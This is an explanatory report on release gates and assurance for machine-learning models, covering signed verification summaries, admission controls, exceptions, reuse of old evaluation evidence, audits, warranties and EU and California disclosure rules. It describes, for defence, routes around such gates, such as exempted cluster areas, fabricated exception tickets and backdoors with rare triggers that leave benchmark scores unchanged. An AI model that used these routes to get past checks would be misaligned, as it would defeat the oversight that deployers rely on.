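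In the retailer's case, the gate at the model registry would evaluate all nine conditions and sign a summary. The production cluster would then check only that the summary is genuine, covers the model's digest, records a pass and is recent enough. The demonstration from the guest post rejects summaries older than 24 hours. Anyone who doubts a summary and has the listed evidence can evaluate the policy again.

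A summary also lets a supplier keep details private. Oracle's *How to use Verification Summary Attestations* explains that the team for the Graal Development Kit, a set of Java tools, uses summaries because it has to keep its build pipeline confidential. A customer who relies on a summary has to trust the verifier's judgement as well as its signature. SLSA requires consumers to accept only specific combinations of signer and verifier, so that they reject, for example, a summary signed with GitHub's key that names Google's deployment service as the verifier.

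A SLSA summary suits a three-way gate less well because its result can only be "PASSED" or "FAILED". A gate should not issue a passing summary while a model is in quarantine. Exceptions are harder to record. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* recommends marking them "waived" instead of "pass", but a SLSA summary has no such result. A company can add its own field for waivers, but under SLSA, consumers should ignore fields they don't recognise, so an outside customer would probably see an ordinary pass.

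A summary may also leave out a fine-tuned model's base model. It can optionally list the number of dependencies at each SLSA level, but without that count the verifier makes no claim about any dependency.

### Where to put the gate

A company can check a model at several points, and each leaves a way around:

| Position | What the gate can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Unapproved datasets and base models | Data that the job downloads while it runs; training on other machines |
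| At the registry | Unsigned or unscanned models entering the company's catalogue | Direct downloads from a public hub; later changes to the stored files |
| At load | Altered or unapproved files starting on a server | Pods that the rule doesn't cover; files that a program fetches after the check |
| At run time | Forbidden network connections; models that have lost their approval | Harmful answers; any damage done before the check |

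A gate before training is easy to overlook. Google recommends verifying a model's signature before training it further, because a compromised base model would affect every model built from it.

The registry is a good place for slow checks, since the gate runs them once and many teams use the result. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) describes how companies increasingly get production models through managed catalogues instead of directly from a hub. Microsoft's Azure, for instance, imports Hugging Face models only if they are in safetensors format and have passed a security scan, and it restricts custom code. A company should also block its servers from downloading directly from the hub, since the catalogue doesn't protect it otherwise.

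A gate at load checks the model files the server is about to use. It has to finish before the program opens them, which is what the tool *Modelstamp* (2026) is for. The files should also be read-only from the check onward, so that nobody can replace them before the program loads them.

Google limits what software can do if it bypasses the company's internal release gate. Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes how the gate works on Borg, the system that runs Google's containers. A new job receives the certificate that identifies it to other services only after the gate confirms that its code and settings meet the policy. Code started outside this system would lack the certificate it needs to reach protected data. A company could do the same for models by giving its customer database password only to pods that passed the gate.

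Google also checks running jobs against the current policies at least once a day and alerts the owners of any that no longer comply. A daily check would be useful for models too, because if a supplier recalls a dataset, a gate that checks models only when they load won't catch affected models that have already been running for weeks.

According to Google's document, developers change machine-learning code so often that human review before each deployment doesn't work well. Google uses alternative controls instead, but the document doesn't describe them.

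### Enforcing permissions instead of believing them

Condition 9 concerns a deployment requirement, so the retailer can switch off the network instead of finding out what the model needs. Tan and colleagues recommend such restrictions for every artifact, including those that pass the gate. They propose minimal permissions, central logs, controlled outgoing connections and restricted file access.

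With these limits, hidden code the scanner missed could read only the files in the support model's folder and could not send them out. The logs would show its attempts to connect, which helps investigators work out what the code was meant to do.

The gate should apply the network restriction itself or test that the prohibited connection fails, rather than rely on a pod's annotations. Annotations are notes that Kubernetes users can attach to a pod, and one such as "network isolation: strict" doesn't block any traffic by itself.

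### When evidence is missing or the gate is down

For each condition, the policy must specify what happens when evidence is missing. Blocking the model is safest but stops many harmless models. Letting it through with a warning avoids delays, but an attacker can then avoid a check by deleting the evidence. Quarantine is usually a reasonable compromise when the publisher can still supply the evidence, provided somebody has time to review the queue.

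Strict policies fill that queue quickly. If a policy has nine conditions and a harmless model meets each with a probability of 95 per cent, independently of the others, the chance that it meets all nine is:

```
0.95^9 = 0.63
```

The gate would hold 37 per cent of harmless models. If harmless models passed each condition 99 per cent of the time, it would hold about 9 per cent. The actual share would probably be lower because failures tend to occur together, as when a publisher that leaves out one document also leaves out others. But each new condition adds some work for reviewers, so a company should add one only if it would act on the result.

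No measured rates of quarantine or exceptions for model gates seem to be available as of early October 2026. Tan and colleagues plan to measure false alarms, how often people grant exceptions, and how many quarantine records contain usable advice. Lees and Chuvakin (2025) report in *How Google Does It* that Google starts more than 4 billion containers a week, but they don't give the number its gate blocks or how often engineers override it.

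The gate itself can also fail. Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed* explains that, by default, Gatekeeper lets requests through when its checking service is unavailable and relies on later audits to find violations. The developers chose this default because they can't know how reliable each user's cluster is. Gatekeeper's *Customizing Admission Behavior* calls it a direct trade-off between availability and enforcement. Sharma's Kyverno policy instead refuses pods when the check can't run, which is the better choice for models whose files can run code on loading.

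But refusing everything can bring down the whole cluster if the gate blocks the components that Kubernetes needs to restart. Cisco therefore advises exempting the part of the cluster where these components run. This exemption is also a way around the gate, so only a few administrators should be able to start anything there.

Companies often introduce a policy in a trial mode that records violations without blocking anything. Lees and Chuvakin write that Google began this way and found that its operations team spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. For new projects, Google now usually enforces the rules almost immediately. A trial period still makes sense for existing systems, and Lees and Chuvakin recommend one to companies that are just starting.

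### Exceptions

Some models will fail a condition and still be worth running. Big Bang's *Kyverno Policy Exception Guide*, written for a US defence software platform, gives a sensible order of steps. The team should first try to fix the problem. If it can't, it should discuss the risk with the security team and then make the exception as narrow as possible.

Suppose Example Labs can't find a digest for the support chats, and the retailer wants to start anyway. After a new scan and with the network switched off, only condition 6 is unmet. The exception could look like this:

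```
exception to:  condition 6, support models, version 3
artifact:      support model, root sha256 = 5c1e...a903
reason:        no digest for "support-chats"
owner:         head of customer service
safeguards:    no network access; staff approve every answer
approved:      7 October 2026
ends:          6 November 2026
```

The owner is responsible for getting the digest or replacing the model before the exception ends. Without an owner, the exception would probably get renewed every month because nobody has a reason to remove it.

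The digest keeps the exception from covering a different model. The examples in Kyverno's *Policy Exceptions* mostly select pods by name or label. One lets any pod in a certain part of the cluster run with administrator rights if its name starts with "legacy-app" and it meets requirements for a security ticket and strict network isolation. But the rule checks only that the ticket field isn't empty and that the pod's annotation contains the word "strict", so a pod with a made-up ticket number and full internet access could pass. Kyverno's feature is still useful because a company can write rules that check whether such requirements are actually met.

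Kyverno normally records an exception as "skip", but an administrator can have it reported as "pass". Companies should avoid this setting because an auditor couldn't tell from the result whether a model met the rules or was given an exception.

Software can enforce an exception's end date. Conforma checks software before release, and its *Policy Configuration* lets the policy's author set the date an exclusion expires. Kyverno's *Expiration for PolicyExceptions* is a ready-made rule that deletes each exception after four hours.

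A release gate needs a faster route for emergencies. Google's engineers can override their gate during an outage, but they have to give a reason. The system records the reason and a snapshot of the code, and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. The daily check then looks for jobs that started through an override.

A similar check is needed when an ordinary exception ends. An admission controller acts only when somebody asks the cluster to start or change something, so deleting the exception doesn't stop a model that is already running. On 6 November, the retailer's support model would keep answering customers until somebody shut it down or the pod happened to restart.

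## When does valid evidence describe a different release?

Suppose the retailer has admitted the support model, and a week later Example Labs sends version 2, which changes only the chat template. The weights are byte-for-byte identical, so last week's scan of them still applies. The evaluation no longer applies, because the template changes the text that the model processes. If the gate accepts the old score anyway, it will be relying on a result that is recent, truthfully reported and genuinely signed, but that describes the earlier release.

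Teams reuse old results mainly because testing has become expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that 21,730 AI agent test runs across nine models and nine benchmarks cost about $40,000. A single run of GAIA, a test for AI assistants, can cost $2,829 with one of the most advanced models. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) describes a leaderboard for agents that play games. When its operators added new models, they kept $367,200 worth of old results for 15 entries that hadn't changed and retested eight others with an updated version of the software that runs the games.

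### Six conditions for an old result

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, a preprint, work out when a gate can safely accept an old evidence record, which is the signed result of one check. The record has to meet six conditions:

1. The signer is authorised to carry out this check. A model team can't certify its own safety test, for example.
2. The check followed the rules that apply to it now, such as the current threshold for passing.
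3. The result is for the same deployment context. A test of how a model answers shoppers doesn't cover its use in a hospital.
4. The digest of every declared dependency is the same in the record and in the new release.
5. The record hasn't expired.
6. The result was a pass.

Here, a dependency is anything that can change the check's result, not just a software package as in earlier sections. For the support model's evaluation, the list of dependencies should include the weights, the chat template, the test questions and the program that scores the answers. If Example Labs declared the template as a dependency, version 2 fails the fourth condition and the gate holds it until somebody repeats the evaluation. If Example Labs left the template out, the old record still meets all six conditions.

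### When reuse gives the same decision as rerunning everything

A team can rerun only the checks that a change affects and still reach the same decision as if it had rerun them all, provided that four assumptions hold:

1. Each check's declared dependencies include everything that can change its result.
2. The same inputs give the same result, at least until the record expires.
3. The signers really ran the checks and reported the results honestly, and nobody else has their keys.
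4. The gate demands a valid record for every required check, and compares it with the actual release.

These assumptions are enough to ensure that every check has the same outcome as in a full rerun, and therefore that the gate's decision is the same. If a check's declared dependency has changed, the old record is invalid and somebody has to run the check again, as they would in a full rerun. If none has changed, the first assumption implies that nothing relevant has changed, the second that a new run would give the old result, and the third that the record contains that result.

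Mukhopadhyay and Nalla conclude that a gate can enforce everything that safe reuse requires except complete declarations. Their conclusion depends on the third assumption, but they didn't test their gate against a signer that an attacker controls. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the company's own release process signed the malicious version, so that assumption can fail too.

### Nine faults and three gates

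Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built a gate that applies these rules and compared it with two simpler ones. The first trusts the planner, the program that decides which checks to rerun after a change. The second only verifies signatures. The researchers gave each gate nine releases with a manipulation or an error:

| Fault | Gate that trusts the planner | Signature-only gate | Full gate |
|---|---|---|---|
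| The planner skips a fairness check after the dataset changes | Released | Released | Held |
| The evidence is for a different deployment | Released | Released | Held |
| Somebody changes a failed privacy result to a pass after signing | Released | Held | Held |
| The model team signs its own robustness result | Released | Released | Held |
| The evidence has expired | Held | Released | Held |
| The policy changed after the evaluation | Released | Held | Held |
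| The team submits a system under too low a risk level | Released | Released | Held |
| Nobody ran a required check | Released | Held | Held |
| An undeclared dependency changed | Released | Released | Released |
| Faults held | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

The full gate also released two legitimate updates and held a release that had genuinely failed a check. The researchers wrote both the scenarios and the gate, so eight out of nine isn't a detection rate for real attacks. But the comparison does show that a signature check achieves little by itself. A signature-only gate accepts an old fairness result for a new dataset because its signature is still valid.

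In the last scenario, the fairness check depended on a definition of who belongs to which group. Somebody changed the definition, but the policy didn't list it as a dependency, so no gate compared the old and new versions.

The extra checks take almost no time, so a company that skips them won't release noticeably faster. On a laptop, 95 per cent of runs of the full gate finished within 0.40 milliseconds with nine required checks, and within 45 milliseconds with 1,000.

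### How often projects leave out a dependency

To find out how common the last fault is, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla examined public projects that use DVC (Data Version Control), an open-source tool for machine-learning pipelines. A DVC project divides its work into stages, such as preparing data, training and evaluation. Here is an invented evaluation stage:

```
evaluate:
  cmd:  python evaluate.py
  deps: model.safetensors, test-questions.json
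  outs: results.json
```

DVC reruns the stage if the command or a file listed under "deps" changes. Otherwise it keeps the old results. This developer forgot to list evaluate.py, so if somebody corrects the scoring formula in that script, DVC will keep the score from the old formula.

Developers can easily omit a file that a stage depends on. DVC's documentation advises them to write code that reads only declared files, but its first example stage lists a data file and omits the script that processes it.

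The researchers replayed 38,083 commits from 714 pipelines. For each commit, they worked out which stages DVC would have reused, then used a program that reads source code to find which of those stages had changed in a way DVC couldn't detect. They called reuse of such a stage stale. DVC would have avoided 83.4 per cent of all stage runs, but 3.3 per cent of commits, across 218 pipelines (31 per cent), involved stale reuse of at least one stage. If changes to the software environment also count, such as a new version of a package, the share of commits rises to 13.2 per cent.

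Among the stages that DVC would have reused, 4.9 per cent of evaluation stages were stale, compared with 2.8 per cent of training stages and 2.0 per cent of data-preparation stages. This is a problem for release gates because they rely on evaluation results.

Incomplete declarations were far more common than stale reuse. In the latest version of each project, 54 per cent of the stages that run a Python script did not declare some of the project's own code. Most of these gaps are hard to notice and cause no trouble for a long time, because the undeclared file rarely changes without a declared one changing too.

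The percentages may not carry over to commercial AI developers. Many public DVC projects are coursework or personal experiments, and companies may declare dependencies more carefully or less. The percentages also count single commits, while a release usually combines many. That gives undeclared files more chances to change, but one of those commits may also change a declared file and trigger a new run. Among the 22 projects with at least five stars on GitHub, a rough sign of wider interest, stale reuse affected 3.0 per cent of commits. The true rate for such projects could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 10.3 per cent, which is too wide a range to conclude much about well-known projects.

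The count has errors in both directions. A program that only reads code misses files whose names the code computes at run time and data stored outside the project. It also counts a change to an imported file even if the stage never uses the part that changed. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla regard their figures as lower bounds, which is reasonable for the number of changed dependencies but not for the number of wrong results.

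### Did the old results become wrong?

The researchers therefore examined 40 randomly chosen cases by hand and confirmed an undeclared dependency in 36. In 14 of these, the change could plausibly have altered the stage's output. The other 22 changes were harmless, such as adding a helper function that the stage didn't use. Their program had flagged the remaining four cases by mistake. If 35 per cent of stale reuse matters, as in this sample, about 1.2 per cent of all commits kept a result that was probably out of date.

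One of the 14 cases involved a benchmark for language-model agents. A developer had rewritten the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, but DVC would have kept the agents' scores from the old prompt.

The Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois uses predictive models to help determine the taxable value of every home in the county. According to its *How Residential Property Is Valued*, the office also publishes its models' code and evaluations of its own accuracy. Until August 2024, the DVC file for the office's main residential model didn't list the scripts that its stages run.

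On 24 January 2024 a developer corrected one line in the evaluation script. The old line capped every estimated value at 1, so an estimate of 300,000 became 1. The new line raises zero and negative estimates to 1 and leaves the others alone. The script uses these values to calculate how uniform and fair the assessments are. The project's instructions are to run the pipeline with DVC's standard command. That command would have kept the fairness figures from before the correction, and a gate that checked the declared dependencies would have accepted them.

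Mukhopadhyay and Nalla found stale reuse in 83 of the 264 commits made before the office's developers added the scripts to the declarations in August 2024, and in none of the 141 commits that followed. The replay shows what DVC would have done by default, but a developer can always force a new run, so these results don't show that the office ever published wrong figures.

The most direct test is to run a stage before and after the change and compare the outputs. The researchers tried this on 40 cases whose stages seemed able to run without outside data or an internet connection. They ran each stage twice on the old version, to check that it was repeatable, and once on the new one. Only three cases produced a usable comparison, and the output had changed in one of them, a project that predicts which customers will leave. A developer had added 13 features to an undeclared settings file, so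 DVC would have kept the old training table, which lacked them.

Three cases are far too few to estimate how often stale reuse produces a wrong result. In four more cases, the two runs on the old version gave different outputs, which violates the second assumption. In one other case, the stage worked before the change and crashed after it, so reuse would have certified a program that no longer ran. The remaining 32 cases couldn't be reproduced at all, ten of them because an undeclared file or package was missing.

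### Finding dependencies automatically

Developers don't have to write these lists by hand. A program can start from a stage's main script, find every project file it imports, then every file those import, and add them all to the declaration. The replay compared this with several other rules:

| A stage runs again if | Stage runs needed | Commits with stale reuse | Including environment changes |
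|---|---|---|---|
| A declared dependency changes | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| A declared dependency or imported code changes | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Any of these or the software environment changes | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| A declared dependency changes, or anybody changes code or settings that no stage declares | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Adding imported code is clearly worthwhile, since it removes nearly nine-tenths of the stale reuse and increases stage runs by 1.8 percentage points. Most of the remaining stale reuse comes from settings that a script looks up by name, which the program doesn't trace. Adding the environment requires more stage runs, but release checks should probably include it anyway, because nobody can tell from a package's version number whether an update affects a result. The cautious rule in the last row loses much of the saving, since developers often change files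 that have nothing to do with the stage.

These results are slightly too favorable, because the researchers used the same kind of code analysis to add dependencies and to decide which stages were stale. A dependency that the analysis can't find doesn't count against either rule. The Cook County developers made the recommended change without knowing of the study, which provides some independent support.

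Tools can also record which files a program opens while it runs. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) mentions Ekstazi, which does this for ordinary software to decide which tests a commit affects. This record would catch a settings file whose name the script builds as it runs, but it would miss a file that the script reads only in rare situations. A company can use both methods and add the files from each to the list.

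Neither method is enough for a language model that runs as an online service. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists what an assessment of such a service covers: the weights, system prompts, decoding (how the software picks each next word), retrieval of documents, filters, caching and routing. A customer can't compute a digest of the provider's weights or filters. It can't rely on the product's name instead, because *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that a result for one version doesn't extend to a later one just because the name stays the same. The customer can ask the provider for a fixed version and for notice of changes. Without these, it should treat its evaluation results as valid only for a short time.

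### Rerunning a random sample

A team can also rerun some of the reused checks at random and compare the new results with the old ones. Suppose a fault makes one check's result stale in n releases, and the team reruns each reused check with probability ρ. The chance that it never reruns the stale one is:

```
chance of missing the fault = (1 − ρ)^n

ρ = 0.10, n = 20:   0.9^20 = 0.12
```

Rerunning 10 per cent of reused checks leaves a 12 per cent chance of missing a fault that affects 20 releases. On average, it takes ten affected releases to find the fault, and by then most of them may already be in use.

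The formula also assumes that a rerun always reveals the fault. If a rerun reveals it only 35 per cent of the time, which is the share of material changes in the audit, the chance of missing it rises to (1 − 0.10 × 0.35)^20, or 49 per cent.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla simulated spot checks on the histories of the 714 pipelines. When teams reran 10 per cent of reused stages and declared each missing dependency they found, stale reuse fell by only 22 per cent, even if every rerun revealed the problem, because developers kept adding files that brought new undeclared dependencies. Stale reuse fell by 55 per cent when teams responded to the first problem by automatically adding all imported code to the dependency list, and by 87 per cent when they did this from the start. A discrepancy in a spot check is therefore a reason to replace the method of declaring dependencies, and the team should also repeat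 earlier checks that relied on the same list.

A biased sample of tests can be much worse than a random one. *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* (2025) ranks models that write code. Between yearly full tests, it tests each new version only on problems that the old version failed, which reduced the text the models had to produce by 77 to 89 per cent. That may be good enough for a ranking, but a release gate should do nearly the opposite and focus on the tasks that the old version passed. Its old evidence consists of those passed tests, and an update may have broken the abilities they measured.

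### How long a result should last

The maximum age in the fifth condition mostly protects against changes that nobody thought to declare. It can't be the same for every check, because the claim that a model answered 90 per cent of certain questions correctly may stay true for years, while the claim that it is the best model available can become false the next day. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) argues against any general discount for age, since an old result is still evidence about the tested system.

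For a malware scan, the gate can treat the scanner's rule database as a dependency and require a new scan whenever the rules change. For the support model, new kinds of customer questions could make an evaluation irrelevant even though every digest still matches, so the retailer needs an expiry date for the evaluation and somebody who watches how customers use the model. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) warns that a claim can become outdated in this way without the system failing a test. *R-BED* (2026) proposes combining regular reviews and monitoring with new assessments after specific events, so that teams don't have to rerun every test continuously. It hasn't yet shown that this works better.

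### Reusing evidence for a similar model

Requiring matching digests can also be too strict. Every round of fine-tuning changes the weights, so the rule would require a new evaluation after even the smallest correction. For evaluations that take weeks, regulators may allow human judgement instead of a digest match.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out such a rule for companies that use the code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. It appears in the chapter on safety and security, which the European Commission considers relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. These companies don't have to repeat parts of earlier risk assessments that are "still appropriate". They can also treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed, for a particular risk, if:

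- they foresee no materially different way in which the new model could cause this kind of harm,
- it scores no higher than the old model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk,
- they know of no other difference that is likely to increase the risk materially.

The benchmark scores must not be higher because the concern is dangerous abilities, such as planning cyberattacks. A gate could compare the scores, but a person has to judge the rest. The test is also weak against deliberate tampering, since a backdoor with a rare trigger would leave the scores unchanged and the company might not know about it.

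If the old assessment turns out to be unsound and the old model no longer counts as a safe reference, the rule gives the company six months to find another suitable reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. A company that reuses test results internally needs a similar rule with a much shorter deadline. It can apply that rule only if each release's record names the old results the release relied on.

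## What can back the claims that no machine can check?

A gate that reuses old evidence relies on the signers having run their checks and reported the results honestly. No gate can test that, nor can it test whether a list of training datasets is complete or whether the publisher obtained the data lawfully. A customer can still have good reasons to believe such claims. An independent auditor may have examined records that the customer never receives. The publisher may also owe damages, face a fine or lose customers if a claim turns out to be false, but these threats only deter a publisher who expects to be caught.

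### What an auditor can see

A gate works with the evidence a publisher chose to send, while an auditor can look for evidence the publisher left out. Suppose the retailer sends an auditor to Example Labs to check the support model's training data. The attestation lists two datasets totaling 40 gigabytes.

The auditor could start with the storage logs. If they show that the training job read 65 gigabytes in a single pass over the data, the auditor knows to ask for an explanation of the other 25. There may be a harmless reason, such as a restart that read some files twice.

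Purchase records and contracts are better evidence on lawful sourcing. They might show that Example Labs bought a third dataset shortly before the run, or that the support chats came from another client whose contract forbids training on them. Interviews can uncover things nobody wrote down, such as an engineer mentioning a folder of extra examples that the team always adds at the end. The auditor can test whether the security team really ran its scan by repeating it on the stored files with the same scanner version and rules.

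To check these claims, the auditor needs access to the accounts and to logs from the storage system itself, since the training team could edit a copy. The auditor should also choose whom to interview. Companies will worry about leaks, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that auditors work at the company's offices or on monitored devices, under confidentiality agreements with penalties. If a company refuses access without a good reason, it recommends that the auditor draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do.

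An audit can still miss a run on rented machines that don't appear in the company's records, or files that somebody deleted along with their logs. It also can't settle an open legal question. For example, if the publisher relied on a copyright exception instead of a licence, a court may have to decide whether the exception applies.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits for developers of frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the most advanced ones. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much outsiders can rely on an audit's conclusions. The table shows what each level would offer a customer with questions about training. The costs are the paper's very rough estimates.

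| Level | Length and cost | Evidence about training | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The company's own written statements | Undisclosed training runs; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2: moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Samples of the logs, parts of the training data, records of computing use, staff interviews | Anything outside the samples; undisclosed runs; sophisticated fraud |
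| AAL-3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All the training data, detailed logs, continuous monitoring | Deception that also compromises the monitoring |
| AAL-4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware attestation, tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

An AAL-1 audit adds almost nothing to a claim about training data, because the auditor largely takes the company's word for it. A customer who hears that a model "passed an independent audit" therefore needs to ask for the audit's level and scope. AAL-2 is more useful. In one of the paper's sample conclusions for this level, the auditor reproduced the company's internal evaluations and confirmed that the company followed its release gate.

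Only AAL-1 was achievable when the paper appeared in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 if companies invested in it, and AAL-3 no earlier than early 2027. Even AAL-3 is meant to find major undisclosed runs, so it could easily miss a small one.

The proposal also largely leaves out lawful sourcing. It covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI, so a customer who cares about licences would have to order a separate audit.

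An audit of one model can also mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may approve the best-known product and never look at a riskier version built for a single client. They want auditors to examine the whole company and to withdraw a conclusion automatically once the assumptions behind it no longer hold.

The auditor's honesty is also a problem, since the company being audited usually pays for the audit. Under the proposal, auditors would disclose financial ties and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay.

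### Promises in a contract

A warranty is a promise in a contract that a statement is true. If it's false, the customer can usually claim compensation. The retailer and Example Labs could agree on terms like these:

```
Example Labs warrants that:
1  the attached list names every dataset used to fine-tune the model
2  it has a licence that permits training for each listed dataset
3  it ran the attached scan on the delivered files

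If any of this is untrue, Example Labs will:
4  tell the retailer within 5 days of finding out
5  pay the resulting losses, up to $2 million

The retailer may:
6  send an independent auditor to inspect logs and purchase records
```

Clause 1 covers only fine-tuning because Example Labs probably doesn't know everything that went into the base model. Example Labs' lawyers may try to add "to the best of our knowledge" to the first two clauses. The retailer should resist this because it would then have to prove what Example Labs knew. Without clause 6, the retailer would probably learn about an unlisted dataset only from a lawsuit or a leak.

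A warranty is worth no more than the publisher can pay. Users of free models often get no warranty, because many open models use the MIT or Apache licence, and both disclaim warranties.

The US government can also use the False Claims Act to recover money from companies that knowingly submit false claims for payment. LOGZONE, a logistics company in Alabama, had two US Navy contracts that required it to follow a federal security standard. The contracts also required LOGZONE to enter a score for its compliance, as the law firm Cohen Seglias explains in *Contractor Settles False Claim Allegations Over Cybersecurity Violations*. Scores range from −203 to 110.

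According to the National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026), the government said that LOGZONE had given itself a perfect score of 110. Government assessors scored it at −170 in 2024. In June 2026, LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144 to settle. The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* says that these are allegations and that nobody has determined liability.

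Foley & Lardner's *DOJ’s LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations* points out that the government didn't need a security breach to bring the case. In an ordinary contract dispute, the retailer would normally have to show that the false statement had caused it a loss.

Honeywell Aerospace faced allegations similar to LOGZONE's about a defence contract and agreed in September 2026 to pay $2,042,518, according to Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement*. McLean's *Top DOJ False Claims Act Official Confirms Significant Upward Trajectory* reports an official's figure of $52 million from nine such settlements in a year. The law firm Hogan Lovells counts seven for 2025, perhaps because it defines the cases or the year differently. It also notes that most settlements begin with a private lawsuit, which the Act allows people to bring on the government's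 behalf. They are often employees, who can know about a false claim long before an auditor does.

A supplier that sold an AI model to a US agency and knowingly misstated its training data to get paid could face the same kind of case as LOGZONE and Honeywell, though neither of those cases concerned an AI model.

### Withdrawing trust from a signer

A customer can also punish a false claim without going to court. If the retailer discovers that Example Labs signed an incomplete dataset list, it can remove Example Labs' key from its list of accepted signers. The gate then blocks every new release from Example Labs. The retailer also has to search the gate's records for models that were admitted based on Example Labs' claims.

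This threat works best against a publisher with a long record and many customers. An unknown publisher can return under a new name with a new key. The threat may also fail when a customer's products all run on one company's model, because the customer may depend on that company too much to stop trusting it.

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors and a supervisory body that could revoke accreditation. This would be more effective than each customer keeping its own list of trusted auditors, because an auditor that approved a false claim would lose all its clients at once.

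### Duties to disclose, to be truthful and to be checked

A law can require a developer to publish information about its model, it can punish false statements, and it can have someone check the statements against the facts. Many laws do only one or two of these. The table shows the legal position as of December 2026.

| Rule | What the developer must provide | Penalty | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
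| EU: summary of training content | A public description of the main data sources | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The AI Office may check the form, but not whether the developer used particular works |
| EU: technical documentation | Records about the model, which the Commission can demand | Up to 3% or €15 million, including for misleading answers | The Commission, which can also evaluate the model |
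| California: Civil Code section 3111 | Twelve kinds of public information about the datasets | None in the section | The section assigns nobody |
| Illinois: SB 315 | A public safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 |

**European Union.** Under the AI Act, anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market must publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the mandatory form. The summary covers all stages of training, including fine-tuning. Developers must name large public datasets and list the websites they took the most content from, which for most companies means the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content taken.

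Developers are allowed to say much less about licensed data, because the rights holders already know about their own contracts. They have to name other private datasets only if these are publicly known. The form doesn't require the exact mix of sources, and developers report the amount of data only in three very broad ranges. So even an accurate summary may describe a private dataset in general terms, which a customer can't match with the digests in an attestation.

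The notice tells developers to report in good faith, accurately and comprehensively. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, may check that they have completed the form correctly, but it won't go through individual works or check whether a developer used specific content. Other laws, such as copyright and data protection, still govern whether the developer obtained the data lawfully.

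A company that modifies an existing model heavily enough to count as a new provider only has to summarize the data it added and name the original model. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish their summaries, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Until then, a customer who looks up the original model may find no summary. Even a published summary may have gaps if the developer explains that it couldn't recover the missing information with reasonable effort.

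The Commission could learn more from the technical documentation than from the public summary, though customers may never see the documentation. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that some open-source models are exempt from documentation duties, unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risks. The public summary is mandatory for open-source models too.

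The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrections and restrict the model's availability in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the AI Office's first formal requests for information to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. According to Mondaq, more than 30 of the companies had not published a detailed training summary or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Arab48 instead says the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about safety and security.

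Early in 2026, before these powers took effect, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* found that leading commercial developers offered only broad descriptions of their data. The duty to disclose evidently achieved little while nobody could enforce it.

The Commission has limited capacity to check claims. Before August, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that 40 people at the office worked on AI safety. The Commission is building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely only on developers' statements, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These will help it check claims about how a model behaves, but will help much less with claims about the model's training data.

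Complaints may therefore be a better source of evidence. A business that builds a general-purpose model into its own system can complain to the AI Office about the model's developer. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) also describes a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers to report violations.

Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI available to Californians to publish information about their training data. AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* (2025) lists twelve items, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether any of the data is under copyright, and whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets. Developers have to post this before each new release or substantial modification. Systems used only for security, for operating aircraft or by federal agencies for national security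 are exempt.

The section doesn't require digests, set a penalty or make anyone responsible for checking. Other laws, such as those against deceptive business practices, may still apply to a false statement. In practice, the section gives journalists, authors and customers a public statement to compare with other evidence.

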